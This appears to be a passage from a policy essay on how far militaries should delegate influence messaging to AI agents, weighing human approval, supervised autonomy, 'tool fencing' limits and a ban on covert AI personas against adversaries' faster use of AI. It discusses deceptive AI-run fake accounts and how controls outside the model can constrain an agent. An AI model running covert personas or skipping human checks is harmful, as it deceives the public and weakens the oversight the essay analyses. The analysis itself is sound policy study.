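Chris Stangle wants a person to approve every AI-written message, and Riggs and Mayazadeh want only people to judge products. Their opponents reply that an officer with 3,000 drafts will stop reading them properly. Stangle's side could answer that a force need not hold more conversations than it can check. That limit makes sense for claims about detainees, but it is stricter than safety requires for gate times, because officers can approve one answer and let software repeat it.

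Others prefer supervised autonomy. Annett supports it for work that depends on speed, and van Diggelen and colleagues favour teams in which people and machines divide the work differently as conditions change. The main difficulty is that a supervisor may notice a bad message only after the audience has read it, and its effects may take weeks to appear. Supporters can solve this problem by limiting the agent to messages whose errors are quick to notice and easy to correct, but someone must first identify which decisions meet those conditions.

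Annett and Giordano propose writing the commander's intent into the system as limits. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* asks whether machines can understand intent as people do, apply it consistently, and consider how an adversary will perceive it. Safin and Balta partly address this with what they call tool fencing, in which the tool itself rejects a forbidden action whether or not the model has understood the intent. Like other limits outside the model, tool fencing can't enforce respect for people's dignity.

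Van Diggelen and colleagues come closest to proposing a ban on covert AI personas. They want those who teach the public about disinformation to be fully open about who they are and what they intend. They would also add covert messages that exploit people's weaknesses to the highest-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which covers prohibited practices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces would need a separate rule. A ban limited to personas aimed at civilians would answer the objection that deception saves soldiers' lives, because it would still permit ruses against enemy forces. Critics can also object that rivals will not observe a ban.

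### Whether restraint loses

One objection to any limit on delegation is that rivals are less restrained. CSIS's *Irregular Warfare*, by Erol Yayboke and Nickolas Wilcox, argues that the US has the models and talent to compete but has been less willing than Russia, China and Iran to use them. Yayboke and Wilcox, who work for an AI company and a defence contractor, want the US "to play the game adversaries are playing". An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that those adversaries operate faster than American doctrine allows.

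*The Last Undefended Perimeter*, published by The Cipher Brief, reports that researchers at Sensity AI documented more than a thousand AI-generated Russian videos, with separate content for Ukrainian soldiers, civilians and Western audiences. The number of videos doesn't show that machines chose the aims or the audiences. The agent campaigns in Iran and China in 2026 are better evidence of delegation, though nobody has shown that they changed many minds.

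Iran was also able to spread the burning carrier story quickly partly because the story did not have to be true. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece describes Iran's aim as making people doubt everything. A force that wants audiences to trust it has to check its claims, and an agent that skips the check saves time but damages that trust.

A warning from Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, supports this point, although he was talking about adversaries. In August 2026 he said that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. He thought this would weaken America's ability to unite people to deter or resist an attack. He also said that his own staff had made deepfakes that outsiders probably couldn't have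 recognised. The headline's claim about a larger conflict goes beyond his quoted remarks, but leaders who can't trust their information could plausibly ignore a real warning or react to a false one.

Bradley called early and credible exposure of hostile behaviour a critical advantage. He is also bringing autonomy to his command "from the battlefield to the back office", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026), and the command has asked for influence agents. These aims conflict if the agents hide their identity. Each discovery of one gives audiences a reason to doubt the next American exposure of a Russian or Iranian fake. Allied analysts might also mistake an American network for a hostile one and spend weeks investigating it.

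Yayboke and Wilcox's example doesn't support using unsupervised agents. They report that many Iranians who oppose their government also resent the US. They attribute this resentment to the bombing and shifting American priorities as well as to Iranian propaganda, and faster posts would not have changed the bombing. Yayboke and Wilcox also want people involved "at multiple points". Another article in Small Wars Journal attributes American delays to commanders who do not delegate permission to the units that could act, and proposes a trained professional cadre to make delegation less risky. Delegating to those units would speed up the work without giving release decisions to software.

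The argument from adversaries' conduct is strongest for defensive work, such as finding and translating hostile campaigns and publishing prepared corrections. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that doing nothing against manipulation could be more unethical than acting and managing the risks. They would start with medium-risk measures, such as slowing the spread of harmful posts and teaching people how manipulation works.

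Giving up covert personas may still put a force at a disadvantage. A rival whose ten thousand fake accounts had befriended people in a town could win arguments the force never hears. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it proved common, the force could first expose the fake accounts and send more officers who speak the language.
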